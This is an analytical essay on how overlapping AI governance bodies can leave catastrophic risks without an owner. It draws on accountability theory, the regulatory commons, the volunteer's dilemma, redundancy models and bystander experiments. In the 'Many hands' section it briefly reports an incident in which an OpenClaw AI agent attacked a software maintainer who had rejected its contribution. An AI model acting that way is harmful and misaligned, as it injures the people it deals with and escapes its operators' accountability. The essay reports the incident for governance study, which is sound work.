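# Accountability gaps among overlapping AI governance bodies

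## What it means for a risk to have no owner

Many organisations share the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), each covering only part of it. Regulators enforce particular laws, government testing institutes examine models, standards committees write technical norms, companies meet in industry forums, international panels report on the science, and some developers hire outside auditors. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen international instruments and institutions and cited an earlier inventory of more than a hundred.

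*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the US think tank Carnegie Endowment, describes the advantages and drawbacks of governing AI through separate institutions. The institutions can divide the work, choose members to suit the issue and start without waiting for a treaty. But where no institution has authority over the others, there can be gaps and duplication, and governments become harder to hold to account. These drawbacks matter most for catastrophic risk, meaning possible harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to a society's basic functions, because the first failure may do too much damage for a society to rely on learning from it.

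A risk has no owner if no body has both the duty and the power to act on it. An accountability gap exists when harm occurs, or a body fails to prevent it, and nobody can trace the failure to a body that must answer for it. The two often occur together, but not always.

### Accountability and its neighbours

In politics, "accountability" is mostly a word of praise. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or an organisation, and the forum can be a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist.

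The consequences must be possible but need not always follow. They range from fines and dismissal to a veto or bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An audit office, for example, can usually expose waste but not stop it. Parliament then presses the minister, who presses the head of the agency. Many AI testing institutes could at most play the audit office's role, which works only if someone with power acts on the findings.

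The definition excludes transparency, consultation and control, which can all be mistaken for accountability. A company that posts a safety report on its website is being transparent, but it becomes accountable for the report only when a particular forum can question it and it may face consequences depending on its answers. Consultation gathers views before a decision but doesn't require anyone to justify the decision afterwards. Control is broader than accountability, since a government can steer an agency through orders and budgets without asking it to explain its actions.

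Bovens argues that accountability, although it judges past conduct, also affects behaviour in advance, because actors anticipate the judgement of the forums they answer to and adjust. Catastrophes cannot be undone, so for catastrophic risk nearly all the value of accountability must come from this anticipation. If governance bodies do not expect to answer for a failure, most of that value is lost before anything goes wrong.

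Official AI documents sometimes define accountability less strictly. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a study of international AI governance instruments, adopts the definition in the European Union's checklist for trustworthy AI. Under that definition, an accountable party is responsible for its actions and their consequences and must be able to explain its aims and reasons. The definition doesn't mention a forum or a penalty, so a developer with a good explanation could satisfy it but fail Bovens's test because nobody is entitled to demand that explanation.

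Accountability is different from responsibility, authority and a mandate. Moral responsibility concerns who caused an outcome and whether they could have acted otherwise, so a person can be responsible for a disaster that no forum ever examines. *Multilevel governance* (Hooghe, Marks and Schakel, 2020) defines authority as the competence to make binding decisions that people regard as legitimate. A mandate is the set of tasks and powers that a law, charter or agreement gives a body. *UN80* (2026), from the news site Global Issues, describes United Nations mandates as decisions by member states that guide the organisation's work. A standards committee may have a mandate to write safety tests but no authority to make anyone run them.

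### Many hands

Even a forum with every power it needs may not know whom to call to account. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He argued that because many officials contribute in many ways to a government's decisions, it is hard to assign moral responsibility for the results to any of them.

One of the cases in Thompson's later *Designing Responsibility* (2017), an oil spill, illustrates how a risk can have no owner. An executive rewards speed, managers on the rig skip a usual precaution, the crew carries on, and a regulator has allowed deep drilling without requiring more spending on safety. Each contributed to the spill, but the damage is far out of proportion to what any one of them did.

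Thompson argues that individuals can still be to blame for what large organisations do. On the standard view, people are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Thompson thinks more people in large organisations meet both conditions than is usually assumed. The excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because it would also clear every possible replacement, leaving nobody responsible for an act that somebody plainly committed. Still, Thompson accepts that the harm can exceed the sum of the blame, even after a forum has given every individual a fair share. Thompson therefore turns to the design of organisations, and proposes that they name particular people to watch for structural defects and answer for leaving them in place. As Thompson notes, this involves even more people, though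 with better-defined duties.

Bovens describes a shortcut in which a court or regulator treats the whole organisation as one actor, fines it, and leaves its managers to work out who did what. This works tolerably well for one organisation. When the contributors are separate organisations, it is again hard to assign responsibility, because each played only a part and they have no common chief who could take the blame for all of them.

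AI adds difficulties of its own. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the European Union's AI Act, finds that control and knowledge of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) are so divided among developers, deployers and others that no participant has a complete view of the risks. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try, because no one who could answer for what happened is available. Its main example is an incident involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in which an agent attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution and the agent's operator could not be identified. One case, 27 interviews and 15 papers make it credible that such arrangements exist but do not show how common they are.

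Political scientists use two terms, regime complex and multilevel governance, to describe how separate bodies relate to one another. A regime complex is a set of overlapping international institutions on one subject with no agreed hierarchy among them. Raustiala and Victor (2004) coined the term in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* to describe the rules on seeds and plant genes, and Guey and colleagues call it the standard way of describing AI governance. Multilevel governance is the sharing of authority among local, national and international bodies. In *Unraveling the Central State, but How?*, Hooghe and Marks (2003) distinguish general-purpose governments nested inside one another, such as a city within a region within a state, from bodies that each handle one task and have overlapping memberships.

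### Four forms of gap

A danger can go unattended among such bodies in at least four ways:

1. Uncovered risk: the danger lies outside every mandate.
2. Leaderless overlap: it lies inside several mandates, and no body leads.
3. Hollow mandate: a law or charter gives it to a body that lacks the power, information or money to act.
4. Unchecked delegation: the body in charge hands the work on to others, and nobody checks what they do.

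In a hypothetical case, a company has trained a frontier model, an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. A single copy is only moderately good at hacking, but several hundred copies working together can find and exploit unknown flaws in the controllers that run water-treatment plants. A small group of people could use these copies to cut off clean water to dozens of cities at once.

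Four bodies each have part of the evidence for this risk, but nobody has put it together. The company's engineers have noticed that copies of the model cooperate unusually well, but they have only seen this on harmless programming tasks. A government testing institute has tested one copy's hacking skill and found it moderate. The national cyber agency has received a series of reports about flaws in pump controllers, but does not know that a customer of the company used the model to find those flaws. A standards committee drafting test procedures has heard from one member that tests on single copies understate what groups of copies can do.

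A risk can lack an owner because mandates are narrow. The institute's charter covers single copies of models. The agency protects government networks, and the water companies are private. The committee writes procedures and leaves particular dangers to others, while the company's legal duties concern its customers' data. This is an uncovered risk, and it can exist even when all four bodies are doing their jobs well. A parliamentary inquiry after an attack would hear four satisfactory accounts and could fault only whoever drew up the mandates. European law already seems to have a similar gap. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, outside firms often build the tools on which AI agents depend, and these firms fall outside the AI Act's main categories because they are neither model providers nor system providers.

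Parliament now widens the mandates so that any of the four bodies may raise the alarm, but none is required to. The institute thinks warnings about hacking are the agency's job, and the agency thinks questions about models are the institute's. The committee expects both to act, and the company waits for instructions. Each would give the inquiry a plausible reason for having waited. This is leaderless overlap, which is close to what the legal scholar William Buzbee calls a regulatory commons.

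Within a country, someone can usually decide which body takes precedence. *The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Raustiala, 2018) points to courts, legislatures and elections as accepted ways of resolving rival claims, and argues that international institutions have no agreed equivalent. Overlap with no lead body should therefore be easier to fix within a state than between states, provided that someone with the authority to fix it notices. Even a single international organisation can struggle with overlap. The UN's *UN80 Initiative* lists duplicate mandates across UN bodies and inadequate coordination among the problems that a review of the organisation's mandates identified.

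Next, parliament names the testing institute as the lead. The institute asks for the company's records on cooperating copies, and the company declines, as the law allows. The institute has six cyber specialists and cannot delay a release, so it publishes a non-binding warning. Thompson describes the same mismatch inside organisations, where people who knew of a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known about it. The UN review also found a growing gap between mandates and resources. A mandate without enough power or resources is arguably worse than it looks, because the danger appears to outsiders to have an owner and the other bodies may relax. After a disaster, it would be convenient to blame the institute for something it could not have stopped.

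So parliament tries again, and gives the cyber agency a clear duty, ample money and the power to block the model. The agency has few people who can test AI, so it accepts the institute's report. The institute, short of time, bases that report on the company's own results. The company ran the tests in the committee's draft standard, which omits testing the model in groups because the committee assumed that somebody with access to the model would do it. Every document is accurate, but nobody has examined the danger. The risk now formally has an owner, because the agency has both the duty and the power, but it relies on the report instead of looking for the danger itself.

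Modern government depends on delegation. In Bovens's account of parliamentary democracy, voters delegate to parliament, parliament to ministers, and ministers to officials and more or less independent bodies. This works because each party calls the next to account. The fault in the invented case was that the parties passed authority and trust down the chain without asking questions, not that they delegated. *Regulating AI Agents* finds a similar weakness in the AI Act, which assumes that firms further down the supply chain can use the assurances and disclosures of those above them to identify and manage risks.

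In this story, each of Parliament's three repairs closed one gap and opened another. Widening mandates covered the risk but created overlap with no lead body. Naming a lead body without giving it powers produced a hollow mandate, and giving it powers without expertise led to unchecked delegation. This sequence is not inevitable, but it is a reason to identify which gap is present before proposing a remedy.

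### Power that answers to nobody

The opposite failure is an owner whose decisions nobody outside can check. Suppose the head of government gives the cyber agency emergency powers. Its director connects the four observations and orders the company to withdraw the model overnight, and the company complies. The agency gives no reasons, the company cannot appeal, and no parliamentary committee may ask about the order. The risk had an owner, which acted in time. But if the next order rests on a mistake or favours a competitor with friends in government, nobody outside the agency will be able to tell.

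Bovens sees preventing such concentrations of power as one of the main purposes of accountability, alongside democratic control and learning. These purposes can conflict. Overly strict control can turn an agency into a rule-obsessed bureaucracy, and a body that answers to many forums may face incompatible demands, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A government that wants the owner of a risk to be both decisive and answerable has to give up some of each.

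### What different kinds of evidence can establish

How often these failures occur, and when overlap prevents them, are empirical questions, and the available evidence is uneven. Formal models can show that a gap may open even when each body acts sensibly, but not how often this happens. Experiments can isolate a cause, but usually among individuals with little at stake. Studies of regulators and international institutions observe real organisations, but overlap is never the only thing that varies. Official inquiries into finance and aviation can establish who knew what and when, but governments mostly order them after failures, and inquiries can have reasons to leave blame vague. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, deliberately declined to assign individual blame; Thompson quotes one of its co-chairs as saying that a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart.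 The record of councils that governments created to close gaps provides evidence of how one remedy works in practice. For AI, laws and charters establish what each body must and may do, and incidents show how warnings travelled in cases far smaller than a catastrophe.

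## Theory: when several possible regulators produce none

In *The Regulatory Commons* (2003), William Buzbee set out to explain how a harm that many people recognise can go unregulated even though several authorities could act on it. Much of the theory of regulation is instead about why governments regulate too much.

The name comes from the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who share a pasture overgraze it because each keeps all the gain from an extra animal but bears only part of the damage. In Buzbee's version, the shared resource is the opportunity to regulate, and the authorities that share it neglect it.

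### How a regulatory commons forms

The process starts with a mismatch between the regulators' jurisdictions and the causes and effects of the harm. Urban sprawl in the United States is one of Buzbee's examples. Municipalities decide what landowners may build, state transport departments plan roads, and federal agencies help pay for highways and set air-quality standards. Traffic and smog result from these decisions together and spread across a metropolitan region that usually has no government of its own. Each of these bodies can influence sprawl, but none has primary authority over it.

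Residents who want something done are therefore unsure where to turn. Some petition the town council, while others lobby the state legislature or write to Congress. Each office hears only a fraction of the complaints, so it underestimates how much people care. An official who still wants to act must first pay for research into the problem, which other authorities can then use for free. If the policy works, the official gets little credit because voters can't tell whose policy was responsible. The policy may also fail because of what others do, as when one town restricts building and developers move to the next town.

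Doing nothing is safer for a regulator because, with so many other authorities around, voters are unlikely to blame any one of them for a bad situation it did not create. Buzbee adds, drawing on behavioural economics, that people treat the status quo as a baseline and dislike departures from it, especially where the harm is dispersed and the regulators are fragmented.

Buzbee expects crises to interrupt this inaction with bursts of regulation, some of it stringent, because public attention temporarily lets regulators earn credit for acting. Several authorities may issue duplicate rules about whatever caused the crisis while related dangers stay unregulated. Extensive regulation can therefore coexist with serious gaps, which is how Buzbee reconciles the theory with complaints about overregulation. For catastrophic risks, though, this process starts too late because it takes a disaster to trigger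 it.

AI governance already contains mismatches of this kind. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that every duty to report serious incidents in its sample applies to a single actor and covers only what that actor controls. If a harm becomes visible only when someone compares several models or deployments, nobody has a duty to report it and no authority is due to receive a report. But a mismatch is only the first step in Buzbee's argument. Officials may also leave a problem alone because they have examined it and judged it minor, which is hard to distinguish from outside from inaction caused by a mismatch.

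### The volunteer's dilemma

Game theory gives a more exact account of why several capable bodies might all hold back. In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a game in which one volunteer is enough to provide something that benefits everyone. Suppose that *n* bodies know of a danger. If at least one of them acts, each gains *b*, but any body that acts also loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*.

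In this game, a body's best choice depends on what the others do. It would rather act than let the danger through, but if another body is going to act, it would rather stay out. Diekmann connected the result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each party feels less duty, or has less reason, to act because others could act too.

Now suppose that the bodies face equal costs, choose at the same moment and cannot communicate. Each stays out with the same probability, *q*. A body that acts receives *b* − *c* for certain. A body that stays out receives *b* unless all the other *n* − 1 bodies also stay out, which happens with probability *q*^(*n*−1), so on average it receives *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)). In equilibrium the two amounts must be equal, because otherwise every body would switch to the better option. Setting them equal gives:

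*q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*, and therefore *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1))

The danger goes unattended if all *n* bodies stay out, which has probability *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). The table gives some values.

| Number of bodies | Chance that a given body acts, if *c*/*b* = 0.1 | Chance that nobody acts, if *c*/*b* = 0.1 | Chance that nobody acts, if *c*/*b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
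| 2 | 90% | 1% | 25% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% | 42% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% | 46% |

A single body always acts because the benefit exceeds the cost. Each additional body makes it more likely that none acts, but that probability never rises above *c*/*b*, so adding bodies can do little harm when the cost is small relative to the benefit.

The benefit in that ratio is the body's own, which may be far smaller than society's. A disaster could kill thousands of people and still do little harm to a testing institute if nobody would hold the institute responsible. The incentives Buzbee describes change both terms, since little credit and shared blame reduce *b*, while the expense of investigating an unfamiliar problem raises *c*. If *c* exceeds *b*, even a body that is the only possible regulator will not act.

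Real governance bodies rarely meet all the assumptions. They differ in cost and expertise, and they can usually communicate with one another. Diekmann's game also has *n* other equilibria, in each of which one particular body acts and the rest rely on it. These equilibria avoid both inaction and wasted effort, but Diekmann (1993) noted that players usually cannot reach them without coordination. Naming a lead body is one way to coordinate.

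Letting the bodies watch one another does not fully solve the problem. Weesie (1994) explained in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* that each player must then decide how long to wait in the hope that someone else will move first, and the delay harms everyone. Requiring only one of the volunteers to do the job doesn't solve it either. Bergstrom (2012) analysed this version in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* and found that inaction still became more likely as the number of players grew. However, a larger group may do better if volunteers can split the work so that each one's burden falls steeply with every additional helper.

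Laboratory evidence is another reason for caution. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments usually find that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but not that the groups fail more often.

### The case for overlap

Buzbee and Diekmann both describe authorities that decline to act. A different tradition, which assumes that authorities try to act and sometimes make mistakes, is much more favourable to duplication.

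Administrative reformers have long preferred a single clear chain of command. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* traces this preference to Herman Finer, who argued in 1941 that ministerial responsibility in a democracy depends on it. Martin Landau challenged the preference in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). The article opens with a flight that had a rudder problem. The pilot landed safely and later told Landau that other features of the aircraft had allowed him to compensate. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is very redundant.

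Landau thought public organisations needed spare parts too. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), a blog post about US defence planning, quotes his warning that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. If only one agency examines a danger and gets it wrong, there is no second opinion to contradict it.

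Suppose three agencies each miss 10% of dangers. If every agency examines every case and their mistakes are independent, the probability that all three miss a given danger is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Together they would outperform a single agency that missed only 1%. No government knows how to build a nearly perfect regulator, so this is a serious argument for having several ordinary ones.

The political economist Elinor Ostrom made a broader case for polycentric governance. Morrison and colleagues (2017) define a polycentric system as one in which many formally independent units choose to take account of one another, cooperating and settling conflicts without a dominant central authority. The idea grew out of work on American cities by Vincent Ostrom and Charles Tiebout. Elinor Ostrom's *Beyond Markets and States* describes how her early research on the California water industry shaped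 her thinking.

Ostrom (2009) argued in *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change* that a single policy adopted only at the global level was unlikely to win enough trust among citizens and firms. Cities, regions and states could start on their own, try different methods and compare the costs and benefits. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* extends the argument and lists at least six advantages of a polycentric approach, including competition and cooperation among decision-makers.

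Some writers on AI have adopted this reasoning. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that overlapping centres of authority create resilience through redundancy, though it also calls for enough international coordination to address existential risks. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) adds that dispersed veto points make it harder for any one interest to capture the system. For example, a company that wants to suppress an unwelcome finding can pressure one regulator more easily than five.

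Ostrom's argument applies only partly to catastrophic AI risk. A city that cuts its emissions makes a small contribution whatever other cities do, but a country that blocks a dangerous model achieves much less if the developer can release it from a neighboring country. Learning by experiment also works best when failures are survivable. Morrison and colleagues report critics' objection that, even for climate change, enthusiasm for polycentric governance rests on untested assumptions about how well new approaches perform and spread. Ostrom also recommended linking the smaller units through information networks, with monitoring at all levels, rather than mere fragmentation.

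### How redundancy fails

Landau's multiplication is valid only if the checkers fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose all three miss the same 5% of dangers, perhaps because they rely on the same company's test results, and err independently on the other 95%, as before. The joint miss rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, roughly fifty times the original figure. Adding more checkers of the same kind would hardly help, because the rate cannot fall below 5%.

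Engineers call this a common-mode failure. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), an essay by the design researcher Don Norman, gives the example of the DC-10 airliner, whose hydraulic lines were nominally separate but could all be cut by a single event. The water-plant case described earlier had the same weakness, since the agency and the institute both ultimately depended on the company's own tests.

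Adding checkers can also make each one less careful. If three independent checkers each relax until they miss half of all dangers, together they miss 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, which is worse than one careful checker missing 10%. The relaxation has to be severe, though, because three checkers still do better than the careful one as long as each misses less than about 46%.

The political scientist Scott Sagan brought these objections together when US officials were adding guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could reduce security in three ways. An extra guard might be working for the attackers, which is a common-mode failure. Guards might shirk because they believed others would respond. And managers who felt safer might take more risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

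To illustrate shirking, Sagan supposed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise work independently, two together are 84% effective, but five are only 56% effective and six are useless.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004) showed how much Sagan's result depends on the subtraction. If each new guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, the force's effectiveness peaks at about 92% and then declines slowly. If the multiplier is 0.95, effectiveness climbs to nearly 100% and stays there well beyond fifteen guards. There was no public data on which curve was right. Interviews with guards and other sources suggested that some American nuclear plants had met the new demands with longer hours, hurried background checks and pressure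 on pay, which could all lower the quality of each guard.

People can also perform better when others support them. Some guards told interviewers they would probably run from a serious attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn thought they would be more likely to fight as part of a stronger force. Similarly, a small testing institute may be more willing to contradict a powerful developer if two other bodies might back it up.

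When does relaxation outweigh the benefit of extra checkers? Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, offers a formal answer. Each member of a team decides how often it will miss an error, with lower miss rates costing more effort, and every member suffers a penalty if an error gets past the whole team. As the team grows, each member chooses to miss more, because a colleague will probably catch the error. The effect on the team depends on how quickly the cost of care rises:

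- If each further halving of a member's miss rate costs more than the one before, members relax only a little and the larger team misses fewer errors.
- If every halving costs the same, the relaxation exactly cancels the gain from extra members. The larger team saves effort but is no safer.
- If later halvings cost less than earlier ones, the larger team misses more.

Cheng's penalty applies in full to every member, however large the team. Regulators who can blame one another may expect a smaller penalty, and a smaller penalty gives each of them more reason to relax.

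A simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported only part of Sagan's argument. Common-mode failure could make a growing guard force less secure, particularly when recruitment outpaced the capacity to supervise recruits. Shirking wasted resources and made common-mode failure worse. Overcompensation alone did not make a larger force less secure, but it left the system more exposed to common-mode failure. The simulation shows what follows from Sagan's assumptions, but it cannot establish how strong the effects are at real sites.

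In these models, the guards share their employer's aim, but government agencies often have aims of their own. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) models a political principal, such as a legislature, that decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies may disagree with the principal's goals and can choose their own policy or effort. Redundancy can help the principal when the agencies' preferences differ from its own. Redundancy helps less if even one agency broadly shares the principal's aims, and collective action problems can make several agencies less effective than one. It can also be unnecessary if the principal can take the task away from an agency that performs badly.

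Ting's result suggests that a government should decide why it wants a second body before creating one. A second body is a sensible hedge against a regulator that has grown too close to the industry. It adds less when the existing regulator is willing to act but short of staff, and the money may then be better spent on that regulator.

There is little evidence on whether overlapping AI rules prevent harms that a single set of rules would miss. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examined 480 AI incidents and flagged 47 of them (9.8%) as breaching two or more regulatory frameworks. It concludes that having several frameworks does not by default provide a safety net. The 47 cases show that harm can occur even when several sets of rules apply. But a collection of incidents leaves out the harms that overlapping rules prevented, so it cannot be used to estimate how often they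 work.

### When overlap helps and when it harms

Overlap protects best when the bodies use different evidence and methods and each must answer for its own failure, even if the others also failed. Different evidence reduces common-mode failure, and separate accountability counters both shirking and the volunteer's dilemma. If three institutes run the same public benchmark on the same model, being in different countries does not by itself satisfy either condition.

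The other major condition is who can act alone. Suppose three bodies review each new model, and each independently overlooks 10% of dangerous models and wrongly objects to 10% of harmless ones. The results vary greatly with how many objections are needed to stop a release.

| Objections needed | Dangerous models released | Harmless models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
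| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Landau's 0.1% appears only in the first row, where any single body can stop the release, but that rule also produces many false alarms. In the last row, the same three bodies let through almost three times as many dangerous models as one of them would alone.

The effect of a veto therefore depends on what it blocks. If a developer needs approval from all three bodies before releasing a model, any one of them can stop a dangerous release, but if a government needs the consent of all three before withdrawing a model, any one of them can keep a dangerous model in use. The dispersed vetoes that *From Firms to Computation* values as a defence against capture can also prevent governments from closing a gap.

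*Two Dimensions of Regulatory Competition*, by Parisi, Schulz and Klick, addresses this question with a general model that compares ways of dividing decision-making power among several bodies. The model builds on earlier work on the anticommons. In an anticommons, the reverse of a commons, too many parties can exclude others from a resource, so nobody makes good use of it. Wiseman treats promising sites for renewable energy projects in the United States as both an anticommons and a regulatory commons, and argues for regional governance as a remedy.

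Requiring joint action also changes the incentives. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) studies games in which at least *k* players must volunteer, and volunteers bear the burden of acting even if too few others join them. In Diekmann's original game, where one volunteer is enough, universal inaction is unstable because any body that expects the rest to stay out does better by acting. When two or more must act together, a testing institute that acts alone spends money and goodwill without changing anything, so all the bodies can keep waiting even if every one of them believes the danger is real.

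## Experiments: what people do when others could act

Seventeen years before Diekmann published the volunteer's dilemma, the social psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested whether people hold back when others could help. They were responding to the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York. The *New York Times* reported that 38 neighbours had watched without calling the police, though later researchers have questioned this account. Darley and Latané suspected that the number of witnesses mattered more than apathy and city life, which commentators had blamed.

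### The staged seizure

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) reports an experiment in which each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom with what seemed to be other students. The other voices were recordings. One of them mentioned being prone to seizures and later began to stammer, beg for help and choke, until the line cut out after about two minutes. The intercom carried only one voice at a time, so the student could not know what any other listener was doing. The experimenters measured how long each student took to leave the room and report the emergency.

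| Listeners, counting the student | Students tested | Reported before the line cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The experimenters waited six minutes. By then, every student who believed they were the only listener had reported the seizure, but only 62% of those who believed four others were listening had.

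Darley and Latané offered three explanations: the listeners share the duty to help, they share any blame for not helping, and each can assume that somebody else is already dealing with the emergency. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It does provide evidence against apathy, because many of the students who didn't help had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help.

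The students also said that the presence of other listeners had not affected what they did, but the results contradict this. If people misjudge their own reasons this badly, officials who tell an inquiry why they waited may be sincere but wrong.

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results from over 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. The effect was weaker when people perceived the situation as dangerous, perhaps because they recognise a dangerous emergency sooner and more clearly. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, described in the magazine *The Psychologist*, participants could help a woman when a man turned violent. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants helped if they were alone and only 6% if another person sat with them. When he was large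 and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

The effect seems to depend on how obvious the danger is at the time, so the severity of catastrophic AI risk doesn't necessarily prevent it. An agency looking at an odd test result is closer to the students in the seizure experiment, where 26 of the 65 said they hadn't known exactly what was happening.

A weaker sense of responsibility may not change behaviour much. *Willingness to Help Women Victims of Intimate Partner Violence* (2024), a Spanish study, asked about 1,560 people to imagine witnessing such violence, either alone or with others present. Participants rated a bystander's responsibility about a fifth of a standard deviation lower when there were other witnesses, but their willingness to call the police or help the victim showed no statistically reliable difference. These were questionnaire answers, though, and people may be less willing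 to act in a real incident than they say.

### One person's chance and the group's

A victim needs at least one person to help. If each of *n* listeners reports with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Darley and Latané used this formula. Applied to the percentages in the table, it gives an 85% chance of help with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. Each student was far less likely to act in the larger group, but the additional students made up for it.

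Students in the larger groups took longer to report the seizure. Forty-five seconds after it began, about half of the lone listeners had reported it, but none of the students in the groups of five had. A similar delay among regulators could be harmless if a problem develops slowly, but very harmful if a developer is about to release a model that nobody can withdraw.

A group can outperform one person even if each member is much less willing to act than they would be alone. If a person alone would act half the time, someone in a group of five is more likely to act as long as each member acts more than about 13% of the time. In Diekmann's model, a group can't outperform a single body because a body on its own always acts, but real bodies sometimes fail to act even when alone.

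Evidence from outside the laboratory is encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) studied surveillance recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, though most bystanders did nothing. On average, nearly four of about 16 intervened. Each additional bystander raised the odds of an intervention by about 10%.

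The 90.9% figure depends partly on a broad definition of intervening, which included calming gestures. Earlier studies based on police files put the figure at 10.8% and 73.8%, although such files probably miss many small interventions. The cameras covered inner-city streets, many of them full of bars, and the study did not randomly assign crowds to conflicts. Philpot and colleagues also did not test whether each person would be more likely to help when alone, so their results are compatible with the bystander effect.

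The most important difference for regulators is that everyone in the street could see the fight. In the water-plant case, each of the four bodies held one piece of the evidence, and each piece looked harmless. If no body has enough evidence to recognise the danger, *p* is close to zero for all of them, and adding a fifth body with another piece helps very little.

### Who gets the blame for a delegated decision

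Bystanders do not choose to have company. Officials often can, by passing a decision to somebody else.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether people can avoid punishment by delegating a decision. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, with 20 points, worth real money, to divide. Player A could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave A and B 9 points each and the two recipients 1 point each. A could also hand the choice to B, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one of the recipients could give up a point to deduct up to seven from the others.

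When A chose the unfair split directly, recipients took an average of 4.27 points from A. When A delegated and B chose the same split, they took 1.31 points from A and 3.96 from B. Players in A's role seem to have anticipated this. Only 17% delegated when recipients could not punish, compared with 56% when they could. In a ten-round version, recipients continued to spare the delegators, and delegation became more common.

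Recipients still punished A more when delegation led to an unfair split than when it led to a fair one. But the best predictor of punishment was how much each player's move had raised the probability of the unfair split. If B is about as likely as A to choose the unfair split, delegating barely changes that probability, so A gets little of the blame. By the same reasoning, in a chain of equally fallible bodies, the blame would fall mostly on the last one to sign.

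In another version, A could let a die roll decide. Recipients then took 2.98 points from A after an unfair result, compared with 4.64 when A had chosen it directly. They took hardly any from B, who had no say, so the total punishment was lower.

However, delegation did not make the recipients worse off overall when they could punish. The unfair split occurred in 38% of groups if A had to decide and 39% if A could delegate. Without punishment, the figures were 65% and 80%. Apparently, it mattered more that someone with a real choice would be punished for an unfair decision than that the right person would be. This is somewhat reassuring about delegation to a capable agency, but not about a hollow mandate, where the blame falls on a body that could not have done better.

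Results were less reassuring in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), where participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, since the person who delegates feels less responsible and the agent feels they are carrying out orders. It may also matter that these participants hired their agents, and so could presumably favour ones who shared little, while chance decided who played B in Zurich. A government that lets companies pick their own auditors is closer to the hiring experiment.

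Voters pay less attention than recipients who have just lost money. James, Jilke and colleagues (2015), in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, asked 1,000 people online how much they blamed English local politicians for badly maintained streets. Some participants read that the politicians helped to manage the work, some that a unit inside the council ran it, and some that a private firm had the contract. The rest read nothing about who managed the work. Compared with participants told that politicians helped to manage the work, those told that a council unit ran it blamed politicians less, but those told that a private firm had the contract did not.

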